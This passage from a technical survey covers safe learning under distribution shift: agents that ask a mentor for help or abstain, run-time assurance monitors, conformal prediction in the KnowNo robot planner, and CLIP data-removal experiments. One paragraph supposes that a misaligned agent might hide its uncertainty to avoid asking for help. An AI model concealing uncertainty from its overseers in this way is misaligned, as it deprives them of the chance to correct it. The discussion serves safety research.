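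Plaut argues that a system should itself request supervision when it needs it, and do something safe until help arrives. He says that there are too few people to watch every system constantly, and that they may react too slowly to stop its mistakes. A second AI system could do the watching, but it might fail in the same unfamiliar situations.

### Two objections

The first worry is that systems will ask for help more often than people can answer. Suppose 1,000 robots each make 100 decisions an hour and ask about 1% of them. If each answer takes a minute, 17 people can keep up. If the robots ask about 10% of their decisions, it takes 167. Plaut answers that, at least where the stakes are high, nobody should deploy more agents than people can partly supervise. He expects commercial pressure to lead some companies to do so anyway, which is one reason he also studies caution without human help.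 But his answer is about what developers should do, and it doesn't make the requests any rarer. Developers have to measure how often a real system needs to ask to find out whether asking is practical.

The other objection is that Plaut assumes a cooperative agent. An agent with goals its developers would reject might hide its uncertainty and avoid asking. Plaut agrees that it probably would, but he intends his approach as part of the training that gives an agent its goals, not as a monitor for catching such agents after deployment. An agent that is unsure of its true objective has a reason to ask, because it can learn more about that objective from the answer.

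This reply works only if the training does. Plaut offers his theorem on asking for help, described below, as an example, but the rule for asking is written into the theorem's algorithm, so the theorem doesn't show that an agent trained in the usual way would learn such a rule. A learned habit of asking could also fail under distribution shift, like any other learned behaviour. Developers who are unsure whether the training worked need a safeguard that doesn't rely on the agent's own reports.

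### Four possible responses

The simplest response is to abstain, as when a pneumonia model gives no diagnosis for an unusual X-ray. Abstaining gives up whatever the system would have achieved, and it is safe only if nothing bad happens in the meantime. Stopping is harmless for a robot in front of a coffee machine but could be dangerous for a car in the fast lane.

Asking a person can resolve the kind of ambiguity in the vase example, because the person may have information that is missing from the training data. This works only if the person is available, answers quickly enough and is right. The person also needs a clear question, such as "Should I move this vase first?", rather than a general report of low confidence.

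Gathering more information is often easier. The coffee robot could look at the vase from another side, or check whether it can reach the machine without touching the vase. This helps only if the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. Plaut notes that more observation won't help predict a fair coin toss. He would leave risky decisions of that kind to a supervisor, who may still choose to take the risk. Experiments can also provide information, but they can cause the damage the system is meant to avoid.

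A fallback policy is for systems that can't simply stop. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), Hobbs, Mote and colleagues give the examples of a car coming to rest in a safe place, an aeroplane circling and a spacecraft entering an orbit that keeps it clear of others. Engineers usually choose such policies in advance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes newer systems that use large general-purpose models to choose or invent a fallback during operation. One of these, FORTRESS, accepts a new fallback if it stays away from known failure states. That is weak protection in an unfamiliar situation, which may contain dangers nobody has listed.

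### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an error costs 10 and a check by a person costs 1, in whatever unit suits the task. For now, assume that the person is always right. If the system's chance of error is $p$, acting alone costs $10p$ on average and checking costs 1. Checking is cheaper when

$$10p > 1, \quad\text{or}\quad p > 0.1.$$

In general, the system should check with a person when its chance of error exceeds the cost of a check divided by the cost of an error. If a check costs 1 and an error costs 1,000, this threshold is 0.001. If an error costs 10 and the person is wrong in 5% of cases, the expected cost of checking is $1 + 0.05 \times 10 = 1.5$, and the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.15.

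The same arithmetic shows when to gather information first. Suppose a second look adds a loss of 0.2 and settles the matter half the time, and the system asks a person otherwise. The average loss is $0.2 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.7$, less than the loss of 1 from asking straight away.

The rule depends on the true chance of error, but the system has only an estimate. Suppose a model reports 98% confidence on some unfamiliar inputs but is right on only 60% of them. Based on the reported confidence, the expected loss from acting alone is $0.02 \times 10 = 0.2$. This is less than the loss of 1 from checking, so the system doesn't check. Its actual average loss is $0.4 \times 10 = 4$. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues worried most about this danger.

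Requiring 99% confidence would catch these inputs. But the model may also be 98% confident on many familiar inputs, and right on 98% of them. Each check on those inputs would then incur a loss of 1 to avoid an average loss of 0.2. The system therefore needs a way to tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

Overconfidence is easier to correct if the model is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. Plaut and his co-authors tested 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. They report that models fine-tuned for chat gave probabilities that didn't match how often they were right, but higher probabilities still went with correct answers. If a model always reports 90% when it is right and 80% when it is wrong, for example, its percentages are misleading, but a cut-off at 85% separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A developer can find such a cut-off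 using labelled examples, but it may fail if the examples don't resemble the conditions of use, as it did for the X-ray model tested at Stanford.

### Run-time assurance

Engineers can use run-time assurance to limit the damage from a controller's mistakes without relying on the controller's confidence. This method pairs a complex controller with a monitor and a simple backup controller. The complex controller, which may be a neural network or a person, runs the machine as long as its commands pass the monitor's safety check. Otherwise the backup takes over.

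Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue in May 2016, when a student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 fighter over Arizona. The aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Here the complex controller was the pilot, but the system would have worked the same way if a neural network had been flying.

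The monitor has to act while there is still time. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. For a car at distance $d$ from a wall, with speed $v$ and maximum braking $a$, the states from which it can still stop are those with

$$v^2 \le 2ad.$$

The car needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The monitor can allow any action by the learned controller until the car is slightly more than 25 metres away, and then brake.

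Most machines have no such simple formula. Engineers can then compute a set of safe states in advance, or have the monitor repeatedly simulate the backup manoeuvre during operation to check that it would still end safely. The Simplex architecture, an early and still common design, responds by handing control completely to the backup, while other designs change the learned controller's command only as much as safety requires.

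The main advantage is that engineers don't have to understand the learned controller. They verify the monitor and the backup once, and don't have to repeat the work when someone retrains the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same principle to recent systems, and stresses that the backup only has to keep the machine safe and need not be able to do the learned controller's job. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) checks the backup during operation instead of verifying it in advance, so the backup can be a neural network too.

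Run-time assurance is also vulnerable to distribution shift, because its proof of safety relies on a model of the machine and its surroundings. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee is invalid if reality differs significantly from the model. If the road is icy and the car can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs 100 metres to stop. A monitor that assumes a dry road starts braking 25 metres from the wall, and the car hits it at about 17 metres per second. Engineers can allow for a range of conditions, but a monitor that always allows for ice will brake far too early on dry roads. Developers who use domain randomisation face a similar choice when they set the width of their ranges.

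The method also needs a definition of danger that a simple program can check. Distance to a wall is easier to define than the value of a vase. Even for cars, according to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), earlier work focuses on requirements such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. A command can meet all those requirements and still leave the car unable to reach its next checkpoint or stay out of a restricted area.

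### Asking for help by conformal prediction

A robot that follows spoken instructions often faces ambiguity that run-time assurance can't resolve. If someone tells it to put the bowl in the microwave and there are two bowls, it should ask which one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a planner that uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

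KnowNo works as follows:

1. A language model writes four possible next steps. The program adds a fifth option, which stands for anything not on the list.
2. The language model gives each option a probability.
3. KnowNo keeps every option whose probability is above a cut-off.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The cut-off comes from practice scenarios for which the developers know the right option. For each scenario $i$, they calculate the score $\kappa_i = 1 - \hat f_i$, where $\hat f_i$ is the probability the language model gave to the right option, so a high score means the model did badly. Suppose there are 99 scenarios and the developers want the robot to keep the right option in at least 90% of new cases. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as $\hat q$. The robot then keeps every option to which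 the model gives a probability of at least $1 - \hat q$.

This works because a new scenario from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. There is therefore a 90% chance that its score is among the lowest 90, in which case the right option stays in the set. If $\hat q$ is 0.8, the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.2. If it assigns 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one, it keeps both and asks which one.

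The language model's probabilities don't have to be accurate. If the model is often confident and wrong in the practice scenarios, $\hat q$ rises and the robot asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues saw this when they replaced their usual language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters. Plans still succeeded in 87% of cases, against a target of 85%, but the robot asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

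For tasks with several steps, KnowNo uses the model's lowest probability for a right option anywhere in the sequence, so that the guarantee covers the whole task. Ren and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, using 400 practice scenarios and a target of 75%. The robot knew only some of the tastes, so it often had to ask. These are the results:

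| Method | Tasks completed | Steps with a request | Trials with a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Simpler rule without a guarantee | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| No help | 38% | 0% | 0% |

Asking for help nearly doubled the success rate, but the robot needed it in almost every trial. Ren and colleagues deliberately made the instructions ambiguous, so a robot with clearer instructions should ask less. *CoFineLLM* (2025) reports that fine-tuning the language model for this kind of planning also substantially reduces requests for help.

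The guarantee holds only if the person answers faithfully, the text given to the language model describes the scene correctly, and the robot can carry out the chosen step. Most importantly, new scenarios must come from the same distribution as the practice scenarios. If the robot moves from a kitchen to a laboratory, the language model might give a wrong option 98% and the right one 1%. Only the wrong option would pass the cut-off of 0.2, so the robot would act without asking. The cut-off doesn't account for such mistakes because the kitchen scenarios used to set it didn't include them.

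The loss of coverage can be large. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tests conformal prediction with five models of chronic kidney disease. The sets of possible diagnoses were supposed to contain the right one for 90% of patients. Four of the five models met this target on patients from the original data. On a demonstration sample from a second database, coverage fell by 57 to 76 percentage points, with one model dropping from 96.7% to about 21%. The second sample was a deliberate stress test, so the usual loss may be smaller.

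Robot developers have become careful about what they promise under distribution shift. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes that worn parts, drifting sensors and changes in the surroundings can break the conformal coverage guarantee. *SentryVLA* (2026) uses a conformal score as a practical warning signal and does not claim formal coverage under shift.

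One remedy is to adjust the safety margin during use. The planner in *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) tests whether new data still resemble the practice data. If they don't, it stops using the old cut-off and adjusts its margin according to its recent errors. This keeps the long-run average error rate near the target without assuming that the data stay the same. But the average can stay near the target despite a burst of errors just after the change, and the planner has to make errors before it can correct for them. This is unacceptable where an error could kill someone, though it may be acceptable where an error means that a robot picks up the wrong toy.

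### The "Heaven or Hell" problem

Most learning algorithms with a guarantee try everything and make up for their early mistakes later. Plaut uses an example called "Heaven or Hell" to show why this fails when a mistake is permanent. An agent has two actions. One earns it a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other earns it 0 forever. The agent has no information about which is which, and it can't reverse its choice.

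The agent can only guess, so on average it loses half of the reward it could have had, no matter how long the task lasts. A better algorithm doesn't help, because the agent learns which action was right only after it can no longer use that knowledge. If it refuses to act, it gives up the chance of reaching Heaven.

Any guarantee therefore needs an extra assumption. Many researchers assume that the agent can recover from every error, or that someone resets it from time to time. Others give it the safety rules in advance. Some redefine success by comparing the agent only with the best it could do from wherever it has ended up. By that measure, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, since all actions there are equally bad. Plaut et al. have tried two other assumptions, that a mentor can help and that the agent has a safe way to abstain.

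### Learning with a mentor

A mentor can show the agent which action leads to Heaven, but having one isn't enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that, in general, an algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They could prove a better result only by assuming that the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn.

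*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) builds on this by proving that an agent can approach the mentor's average reward per step while the share of steps on which it asks for help shrinks towards zero, as the number of steps $T$ grows. The agent starts with no knowledge of its environment, never returns to the start and can make permanent mistakes. When it asks, the mentor shows it what to do in the current situation.

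The proof needs some way to carry knowledge from one situation to another. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $\pi^m(s)$ be the mentor's action there. The assumption, called local generalisation, is that for any two situations $s$ and $s'$

$$|\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))| \le L\,\|s-s'\|.$$

Here $\|s-s'\|$ is the distance between the situations and $L$ is a constant. If the agent does in $s$ what the mentor did in $s'$, the risk changes by at most $L$ times that distance.

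At each step, an ordinary learning algorithm predicts the mentor's action. The agent then compares the current situation with earlier ones where it asked the mentor because they were unfamiliar and the mentor took the predicted action. If the distance to the most similar one is greater than a threshold $\varepsilon$, the agent asks the mentor and copies the answer. Otherwise it follows the prediction. It also asks at random now and then to give the learning algorithm more examples.

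A wrong prediction in a familiar situation adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk, and the learning algorithm makes only a limited number of them. The agent also runs out of unfamiliar situations, because a limited space has room for only so many points that are more than $\varepsilon$ apart. With a suitable $\varepsilon$, the limits on the total lost reward and on the number of requests both grow roughly as

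$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out the other factors, the share of steps with a request is then $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. With one dimension and a million steps, that is about 3%. With ten dimensions it is 53%, and it falls to 1% only after $10^{44}$ steps. These are upper limits, and a real agent might ask far less. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the limits barely improve on constant asking when $n$ is large, and suggest that starting with some training data would help.

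The assumption of local generalisation is often reasonable. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. The assumption that a mentor answers every request at once is plausible for a robotic surgeon with a human surgeon in the room, but not for a car about to crash. The mentor can be imperfect, but then the agent is guaranteed only to do about as well as that mentor. The agent must also observe its situation completely and know in advance which kinds of policy the mentor might follow. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs too much computation.

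### Learning to abstain without a mentor

Liaw and Plaut (2025) remove the mentor in *Learning When Not to Learn*. Their agent already has a policy that works in familiar conditions, and at each step it either follows the policy or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, while following the policy gives a reward of at most 1, with no lower limit. The agent sees the result only when it follows the policy, so it learns nothing by abstaining.

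The agent measures how unfamiliar an input is by its distance from a point that represents fully familiar conditions. The policy earns a positive reward at that point, and its average reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. At distance 5 with $L = 1$, for instance, it can't lose more than 5 on average. This limit lets the agent escape the "Heaven or Hell" problem by trying slightly unfamiliar inputs.

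The algorithm draws a ball of radius $\ln T$ around the familiar point and divides it into small cubes. The agent always abstains outside the ball. Inside, it follows the policy in each cube until the results there show that the policy does harm, and from then on it abstains in that cube. For a million steps the radius is about 14, so with $L = 1$ a mistake costs about 14 at most, apart from random noise. The total expected loss, compared with always making the better choice, is at most of the order of

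$$T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1} + T\,\Pr(\|x\| \ge \ln T),$$

leaving out constant factors. The first term is the cost of learning inside the ball. The second is the reward the agent may miss by abstaining outside it. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the average loss per step shrinks to zero as $T$ grows.

Liaw and Plaut also proved that caution is necessary but not always enough. If very distant inputs are common enough, an agent that always follows its policy on the first input can have an infinite expected loss. But if every input is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee a good result, because the agent can't safely find out whether its policy works, and if it abstains forever it may miss a reward of 1 at every step.

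The guarantee is useful only for very long runs. With one dimension and a million steps, the first term is about 1.9 million, but an agent that always abstains can lose at most a million. At a billion steps, the first term is about 43% of the maximum loss from always abstaining. The word "irreparable" also has a limited meaning here. No amount of later reward makes up for a death, yet the algorithm will risk larger mistakes in longer runs because it has more time to earn back the loss.

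Some of the other assumptions are hard to meet. Doing nothing is safe for a program that reads X-rays, if a doctor reads the ones it skips, but an aeroplane in flight needs a real fallback policy. The inputs must be independent draws from one fixed distribution. Conditions of use can therefore differ from training but can't keep changing, which excludes most robots, because their actions affect what they see next. The developer must also know $L$ and the amount of noise in the rewards. Risk can also jump suddenly, as at the edge of a cliff.

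Both theorems assume that the agent can measure exactly how unfamiliar its situation is. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. For the coffee robot, the measure must place a table with a small vase far from every table in its training, even though almost every pixel looks the same. It must place a different brand of coffee near the training examples, though the new brand may change just as many pixels, or the robot will keep asking about things that don't matter.

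## Does varied training help in conditions that were absent from training?

Broadly trained models such as CLIP and Whisper do well on many shifted test sets, but researchers disagree about why. Varied training may teach features that carry over to new conditions, or it may only expose the model to the test conditions in advance. A model that has seen cats in photographs, paintings and cartoons may learn to recognize them by the outline of their ears, which also works in a sketch. But if its training data already contained sketches of cats, a good score on sketches is weak evidence of how it would do in conditions that were absent from training.

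Researchers tell the two explanations apart by removing examples of the test condition from the training data and measuring how much accuracy remains. Most of this work uses CLIP, because researchers can retrain it from scratch on data they choose from open collections of captioned images.

### Removing near-duplicates

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) looked for training pictures that closely resemble individual test pictures. The training pictures came from LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures, and the test pictures came from ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketches of the objects in ImageNet. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the sketches, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's own training set. CLIP's accuracy was about 35% on sketches with no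 similar picture in the training data and up to 69% on sketches with a duplicate.

This correlation doesn't prove that the similar pictures caused the higher accuracy, since common objects may be both easier to recognise and more often drawn. The researchers therefore removed the similar pictures and trained CLIP again:

1. They measured the similarity of two pictures by comparing the numerical descriptions that an existing CLIP model gave them.
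2. For each test sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set.
3. They removed every LAION picture that was more similar to the sketch than that one.

Removing 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures left training data that were no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is. CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. Models trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary pictures, would score about 14% on the sketches, based on the usual relationship between the two accuracies. CLIP's lead of about 36 points over such models therefore shrank by only about 5 points.

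Mayilvahanan and colleagues pointed out a gap in this evidence that features carry over. If the test included a sketch of a dog, they removed very similar sketches of dogs from the training data but kept sketches of cats. They did not try to remove all sketches because they weren't sure where the style ends, for instance whether a tattoo should count as a sketch.

### Removing whole styles

A year later, largely the same group found a workable definition. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, separated photographs from "renditions", which include drawings, paintings and graphics. They filtered a version of LAION without internal duplicates, about 200 million pictures, as follows:

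1. One researcher labelled 19,000 random pictures as natural, rendition or ambiguous. The main criterion was texture. Pictures that kept fine texture counted as natural, and pictures with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions.
2. The group trained classifiers on 13,000 of these pictures and used the others to check them.
3. They set each classifier's cut-off so that 98% of the pictures it accepted in a check were right.
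4. They discarded every picture that neither classifier clearly accepted, about 64% of the collection.

This left 57 million photographs, which they called LAION-Natural, and 16 million renditions. The strict cut-offs discarded many ordinary photographs, but a clean set mattered more for the experiment than a complete one. The test sets also contained mistakes, so the group cleaned them too. In a test set of paintings, 101 of the 1,000 pictures they checked were natural images.

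They then trained CLIP on different mixtures of the same total size. These are the average accuracies on the cleaned test sets:

| Training data, about 57 million pictures | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. The loss was about as large in smaller experiments, which used 4 million to 57 million training pictures. In these experiments, models trained only on photographs were about 40% as accurate on most rendition test sets as models trained on random LAION samples.

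The two studies' results are consistent because the 2023 model had still trained on many drawings, though not on close matches for the test drawings. When the group ran the new classifiers on the 2023 training set from which they had removed the matches to all six test sets, at least 6.4% of the remaining pictures, or more than 11 million, were renditions. So CLIP can do well on a sketch without having trained on a nearly identical one, but it does much worse if it has trained on no drawings.

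Training on photographs still helped the model recognize drawings. Its accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance with hundreds of categories, and models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions in training to reach the same accuracy on renditions. Some of the 17.8% may come from renditions that the filter missed, since an error rate of 2% would leave more than a million pictures in LAION-Natural that should have been removed. The researchers also didn't match the objects shown in the photographs to those in the renditions. If certain objects appear mostly in drawings, removing the drawings also removed most of the training examples of those objects.

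LAION-Natural has varied subjects, places and cameras, but nearly all its images share one broad style. The 2024 experiment shows that training on varied photographs is a poor substitute for training on drawings. It doesn't test whether training on several other styles would prepare a model for a new style.

### Training on other styles

Kempf and colleagues tested this directly on smaller datasets. In the sketch results described earlier, full coverage, meaning other styles plus sketches of the tested objects, raised accuracy by 24.8 points over photographs alone. Variety without any sketches provided

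$$\frac{30.1-19.5}{44.3-19.5} = \frac{10.6}{24.8} \approx 43\%$$

of that gain. Their results allow the same calculation for four other styles:

| Tested style | Photographs only | Other styles added | Tested style fully covered too | Share of the gap closed by variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 20.3% | 27.4% | 36.6% | 44% |
| Sketches | 19.5% | 30.1% | 44.3% | 43% |
| Infographics | 11.8% | 13.6% | 18.8% | 26% |
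| Quick doodles | 0.8% | 4.8% | 51.5% | 8% |
| Paintings | 34.1% | 33.8% | 41.8% | None |

Both explanations are partly right, and the balance between them depends on the style. Variety helped most when the training data included a related style. Training on clip art and paintings helped most with sketches, and training on sketches helped most with clip art. Training on other styles didn't help with paintings, perhaps because paintings are already close to photographs. It helped only a little with doodles, perhaps because a few quick strokes have little in common with anything else in the data.

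These shares are rough because the tests covered only 15 kinds of object and the result depends on what counts as full coverage. A model trained on photographs and sketches, with no other styles, scored 50.3% on the tested sketches. If that score is the standard for full coverage, variety closed only 34% of the gap. The gains were smaller with larger base collections. With about 10 million pictures from the web, adding other styles raised accuracy on sketches only from 48.3% to 51.2%, probably in part because that collection already contained many drawings.

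Even a model that had trained on some doodles could not recognise doodles of other objects. Kempf and colleagues first suspected the captions. Half of them named the style, so the model might have matched doodles to the word "doodle" instead of to the object. But when they retrained it with captions that never named the style, it recognised only 0.7% of doodles of objects it had not seen as doodles. They compared the network's intermediate steps and found that doodles shared less of the processing than other styles did. If a model handles doodles separately, what it learns about lions from photographs doesn't help it recognise a doodle of a lion.

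### When partial coverage hurts

Training on sketches of some objects can make a model worse at recognising sketches of others. When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of 330 other kinds of object to the varied training data, accuracy on sketches of the 15 tested kinds fell from 30.1% to 28.1%. They suspected that the model had learned the shortcut that a sketch always shows one of those 330 kinds. In the test it had to choose among all 345, so the shortcut would have favoured wrong answers.

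To check this, they replaced those sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the 345 options. Accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9%, which closes about 70% of the gap between training on photographs only and full coverage. This rise is much clearer evidence for the shortcut than the original two-point drop, which was not much larger than the variation between training runs and did not occur with clip art.

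A hospital network could have the same problem. Suppose it buys a new scanner and at first uses it only for patients with suspected fractures. A model trained on all the network's scans may learn that images from the new scanner show either a fracture or nothing, and so miss a tumour in one of them. The training data includes images from the new scanner and images of tumours, but no images of tumours from the new scanner.

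The good result with unrelated sketches may also explain the 2023 finding about CLIP. The model in that study was trained without the sketches most similar to those in the test, but its training data still included millions of other drawings. Kempf and colleagues suggest that it combined what it had learned about drawings with what it had learned about the objects from photographs, though they say other causes are possible.

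### Mixing data sources

Developers of large models usually add whole sources of data, such as a photo site or an encyclopedia, rather than one style at a time. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained separate CLIP models on captioned pictures from six sources, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo company Shutterstock. No source was best for every shift. Shutterstock's pictures gave the best results on sketches, while Reddit's gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. On ImageNetV2, all six sources gave nearly the same effective robustness.

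For each shift, CLIP trained on a mixture of two sources was less robust than CLIP trained on the better source alone. The team trained CLIP on 7.5 million pictures from Flickr and 7.5 million from LAION, and compared it with models trained on 15 million pictures from either source. The mixture's effective robustness lay between theirs, even when the team used all 30 million pictures. Changing the proportions moved the result smoothly from one source's line to the other's.

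Nguyen and colleagues also proved that this happens in a simple linear model. Let $a$ measure how well what a source teaches fits the shifted test, and let $b$ measure how well it fits the ordinary test. The slope of the source's accuracy line is then proportional to $a/b$. Training on equal amounts from two sources averages what they teach, so the new slope is proportional to

$$\frac{a_1+a_2}{b_1+b_2},$$

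which always lies between $a_1/b_1$ and $a_2/b_2$. For example, if the sources have ratios of 0.4/0.8 = 0.50 and 0.6/0.75 = 0.80, the mixture has 1.0/1.55 ≈ 0.65.

Because this model only averages, it can't drop a shortcut altogether. The learner in the photo studio example does so once enough pictures come from Studio B, and real networks can too, but the CLIP experiments showed no sign of such a jump. They did not rule it out for other mixtures, especially since each of the six sources already contained a range of styles.

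The result is evidence against adding sources merely to have more of them. It is consistent with the gains on sketches, because photographs alone were a poor source for sketches and most of the added styles resembled sketches more closely. A developer who knows which shift is coming should favour the source that suits it, but one who doesn't know can still use a mixture to avoid depending entirely on the wrong source.

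### Why pre-training doesn't fix biased data

Many developers get variety by starting with a model pre-trained on a broad collection of data, then fine-tuning it (training it further) on a smaller set for their own task. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, argue that pre-training can help when the inputs are new, but not when the inputs are familiar and the task data were biased. Suppose a model must tell cats from dogs. Pre-training can help if all the task's pictures were taken by day and the model is used at night. It doesn't help if 90% of the cats in those pictures were indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors, and the pattern is reversed in use.

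They proved this for logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results. If training starts from weights $w_{\text{init}}$ and runs until the loss stops falling, the final weights are

$$\hat w = w^*_{\text{ref}} + \mathrm{proj}_{W_{\text{ref}}^{\perp}}\, w_{\text{init}}.$$

The first term depends only on the task data, and the second is the part of the starting weights that concerns kinds of variation the task data lacks.

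If a model is trained only on daytime pictures, a feature for darkness is always 0 in training. It never affects the answer, so training never changes its weight. If that weight starts at a random value of 3 in favour of "dog", the model will tend to call every animal a dog at night. If pre-training has already set the weight near 0, darkness will have little effect on the model's answers. But a feature for indoor settings varies in the task data, so training gives it the same weight from any starting point, and a good starting weight makes no difference.

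Neural networks are more complicated, but they behaved similarly in experiments. In one, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tinted ImageNet's training pictures so that the tint often indicated the correct label, then made the tints random in the test. Pre-trained models had almost no effective robustness to this change. They had substantial effective robustness when tints appeared only in the test, or when the test pictures were upside down. The team also tested 55 pre-trained models that other developers had fine-tuned on ImageNet. None had more than 1.8 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, whose pictures look much like ImageNet's, though some had far more on sketches.

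Fine-tuning a pre-trained model on a small, unbiased dataset can make it more robust than fine-tuning it on a large, biased one. In the CelebA portraits, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can use gender as a shortcut for hair colour. A CLIP model fine-tuned on the whole dataset was hardly more robust than models trained from scratch. The same CLIP model was both accurate and much more robust when fine-tuned on just 32 portraits of women and a copy of each with the hair colour edited, even though this set contained no men.

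These experiments show that a model can keep the benefit of broad coverage through fine-tuning on narrow data, which both explanations predict. They don't show that pre-training prepares a model for conditions it has never met, because CLIP's pre-training data surely included men and night-time photographs. The upside-down pictures are better evidence that features carry over, since such pictures are presumably rare on the web, but nobody removed them from the pre-training data to check.

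### Current frontier models

Companies keep the training data of the leading commercial models secret, so outsiders can't repeat the removal experiments on them and can only test the finished models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as the names or layout but should be equally difficult.

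The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get a whole family right across four tries at each question, or 16 answers in all. The same five models averaged 85.8%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on whole families, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0%. Almost every model could solve at least one question in nearly every family, so failures seldom came from a complete lack of ability.

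Some of these failures look like the effect of distribution shift. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a family of four questions, it usually had trouble with exactly one and solved the other three on every try. In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked. For example, it gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after the researchers had changed a key condition. A model that had learned to reason through the riddle, not just recall its usual answer, should have noticed the change.

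But the test can't show how much of the unreliability comes from shift. About 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects, which a model could also make on familiar pictures. The models did about equally well on the original questions and the variants, but both were new, so the test doesn't compare familiar conditions with unfamiliar ones. The researchers had kept only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong, so the scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues also did not examine any training data, so nobody can tell which questions were very different from what the models had learned.

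### An experiment that would settle the question

A company could find out how well variety carries over in its own models without publishing its data. It would train three versions of a model with the same design and the same amount of data:

1. The narrow version trains on data from a few ordinary conditions.
2. The broad version trains on the company's usual mixture, from which the company has removed every example of one chosen condition.
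3. The full version trains on the usual mixture with that condition included.

The chosen condition might be sketches, thermal images or a regional accent. An outside group would choose it, keep the test set secret and check random samples of the broad version's data for examples of the condition that the filter missed. The filter would have to discard doubtful examples, as LAION-Natural's did. The result would be the share of the gap between the narrow and full versions that the broad version closes, as in the calculation for sketches.

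The group would need perhaps a dozen conditions, some similar to the remaining data and some very different, because the share for CLIP ranged from zero to 44%. If the broad version closed most of the gap even for the very different conditions, varied training would be producing features that carry over. If it closed the gap only for conditions similar to ones in the data, developers would still have to find data for the others or detect them when the model is in use.

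Training three versions of a frontier model for each condition would be very expensive, so the company would probably train smaller models of several sizes and check how the share changes with size. If it rose steadily, the largest models might handle conditions absent from training much better than CLIP did.

After a model's release, outsiders could, without the company's help, invent a condition such as a new drawing style that people can read easily. They could then compare the model's accuracy on that style with its accuracy on an established style that people find equally easy. This would show whether the model stays accurate in the new condition, but not whether varied training data was the reason.

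## Do methods that use domain labels beat pooling the data?

Advocates of domain-aware training expect worst-group training, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and feature matching to do clearly better on an unseen domain than pooling the data, while advocates of broad data expect little improvement. Until 2020 many papers reported clear gains from these methods, but each team used its own network, tuning and test procedure, so it was unclear what caused them.

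### DomainBed

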